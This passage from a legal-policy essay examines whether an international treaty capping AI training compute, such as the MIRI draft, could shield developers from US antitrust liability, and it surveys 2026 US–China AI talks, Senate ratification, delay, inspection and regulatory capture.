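Developers could also face claims under state antitrust law. Some states, including California, allow people who bought through an intermediary to sue, and in *California v. ARC America* (1989) the Supreme Court held that federal law does not prevent this. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) explains that treaty obligations and the statutes that implement them override contrary state law. A state therefore could not punish a developer for obeying a federal cap. But if Congress gave developers a defence only against federal antitrust claims, state claims over a negotiated cap might survive. Developers also could not rely on a treaty that Congress had not implemented, since the Supreme Court in *Medellín* left Texas free to apply its own law.

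### Would a treaty help with comity?

A treaty would make it easier for a foreign developer relying on comity to show a true conflict. China's or Europe's implementing law might impose the binding duty that is missing today. The treaty would also make a foreign government's account of that law more credible, because the government would have publicly accepted the obligation before anyone sued.

A treaty would favour dismissal under *Mannington Mills*, which lists whether a treaty covers the subject as one of its factors. Reciprocity and foreign relations would also favour dismissal, because the United States would have promised the same restraint, and a judgment against a participant might put the United States in breach of that promise.

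Comity would matter least under the best-designed treaty, because a Chinese developer that merely obeyed a Chinese cap would have made no agreement that needed excusing. Comity would become important if a treaty required companies to coordinate and Congress had not protected them. Even the American developer could then invoke the treaty, because it would bind the United States. The developer could cite the 1804 rule against reading statutes to violate international law, on which Justice Scalia relied in *Hartford Fire*.

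A judge might accept that argument and hold that section 1 does not cover coordination under the treaty. But scholars disagree about whether the rule applies to treaties that Congress has not implemented. A judge could also object that the developers were asking the court to do what *Medellín* reserved for Congress.

### Where the talks stand

By early December 2026, neither government had publicly proposed a binding limit on training in the talks between Washington and Beijing. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, and *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly,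 Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Trump said he meant to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Because the Department enforces section 1, that gives developers little reason to hope for an exemption.

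In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the US and China to share methods for testing models and to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plans included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Two days before the two countries' leaders met again, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

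At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI regulation and Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported his view that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The leaders' next meeting was due in Miami in mid-December.

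None of these commitments requires a company to stop training. An alert might lead one government to order a halt, but until it did, developers that slowed down together in response to the alert would be doing so voluntarily.

### What the draft treaties would require

Researchers have gone further than governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, the California research institute. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) kept both figures. The threshold for the ban is one hundredth of the 10^26 operations used in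 the examples above.

Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, each country "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above the limit and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. A related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides that each country "shall prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence. Its drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*).

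Both drafts have governments decide the limit, which is safer under *Fisher*. But an American judge would probably read "agrees to ban" as a promise that the United States would pass a law, much as Roberts read "undertakes to comply". The word "shall" sounds more immediate, but it still requires a government to prohibit something. Under either text, American developers would need an implementing statute before they could claim to be obeying a legal limit.

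The MIRI draft would also let the head of a technical body change the threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes an international agency that would agree on computing limits, which would then have legal force in the member countries.

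After the methyl bromide case, neither arrangement could bind American companies by itself. The American veto in the MIRI draft would protect the government's interests, but a diplomat's vote on an international council does not change domestic law. Congress could fix this by directing an American agency to adopt each new limit quickly, within boundaries set by statute. If the international body lowered the cap, developers that complied before the agency acted would be safer under antitrust law if each decided to do so separately.

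### Votes, delay, inspection and capture

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although the United States had been the first country to sign it. Congress can instead approve an international agreement through an ordinary statute, which needs a majority in each house, though opponents can usually force supporters to find 60 votes in the Senate. The same statute could set the training limit and protect companies from antitrust claims. This route is probably more practical because it avoids the two-thirds vote and developers need a statute anyway.

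Delay is a serious objection to using a treaty for a technology that changes so quickly. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the Senate consented in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing statute in October 1998. The EPA issued its first rule under the Montreal Protocol only eleven months after the protocol was signed, because the Clean Air Act already gave the agency the power it needed. Before negotiations on an AI treaty finish, Congress could similarly authorise a regulator to impose training limits.

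Even a treaty adopted promptly could soon become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If the trend continued, a training run of 10^26 operations could achieve after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10^26. The treaty's training limit would have to keep falling to hold capabilities steady, and each reduction would need a valid basis in American law.

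Verification would be intrusive. Under the MIRI draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would need monitoring. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each training run above the lower threshold, and would check its code. Many senators would object to giving Chinese officials that access. But government inspection has an antitrust advantage over a private scheme, in which developers' checks on one another are evidence of their agreement. Government inspectors would be enforcing the law, as long as they did not pass one developer's plans to its rivals.

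Regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit, would remain a danger. The EPA gave CFC allowances to existing producers for free, and limits on supply threatened to give those producers windfall profits. Congress began taxing the chemicals in 1990, at $1.37 a pound for the most common ones, partly to recover those profits. A training cap could give leading AI developers a similar windfall.

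Antitrust law would offer little help against such a cap. Under *Fisher*, companies can safely obey a limit the government has imposed, and their lobbying for it is also normally protected. Congress would have to build safeguards into the statute, for example by auctioning allowances instead of giving them to the largest developers, or by making the cap expire unless legislators renewed it.
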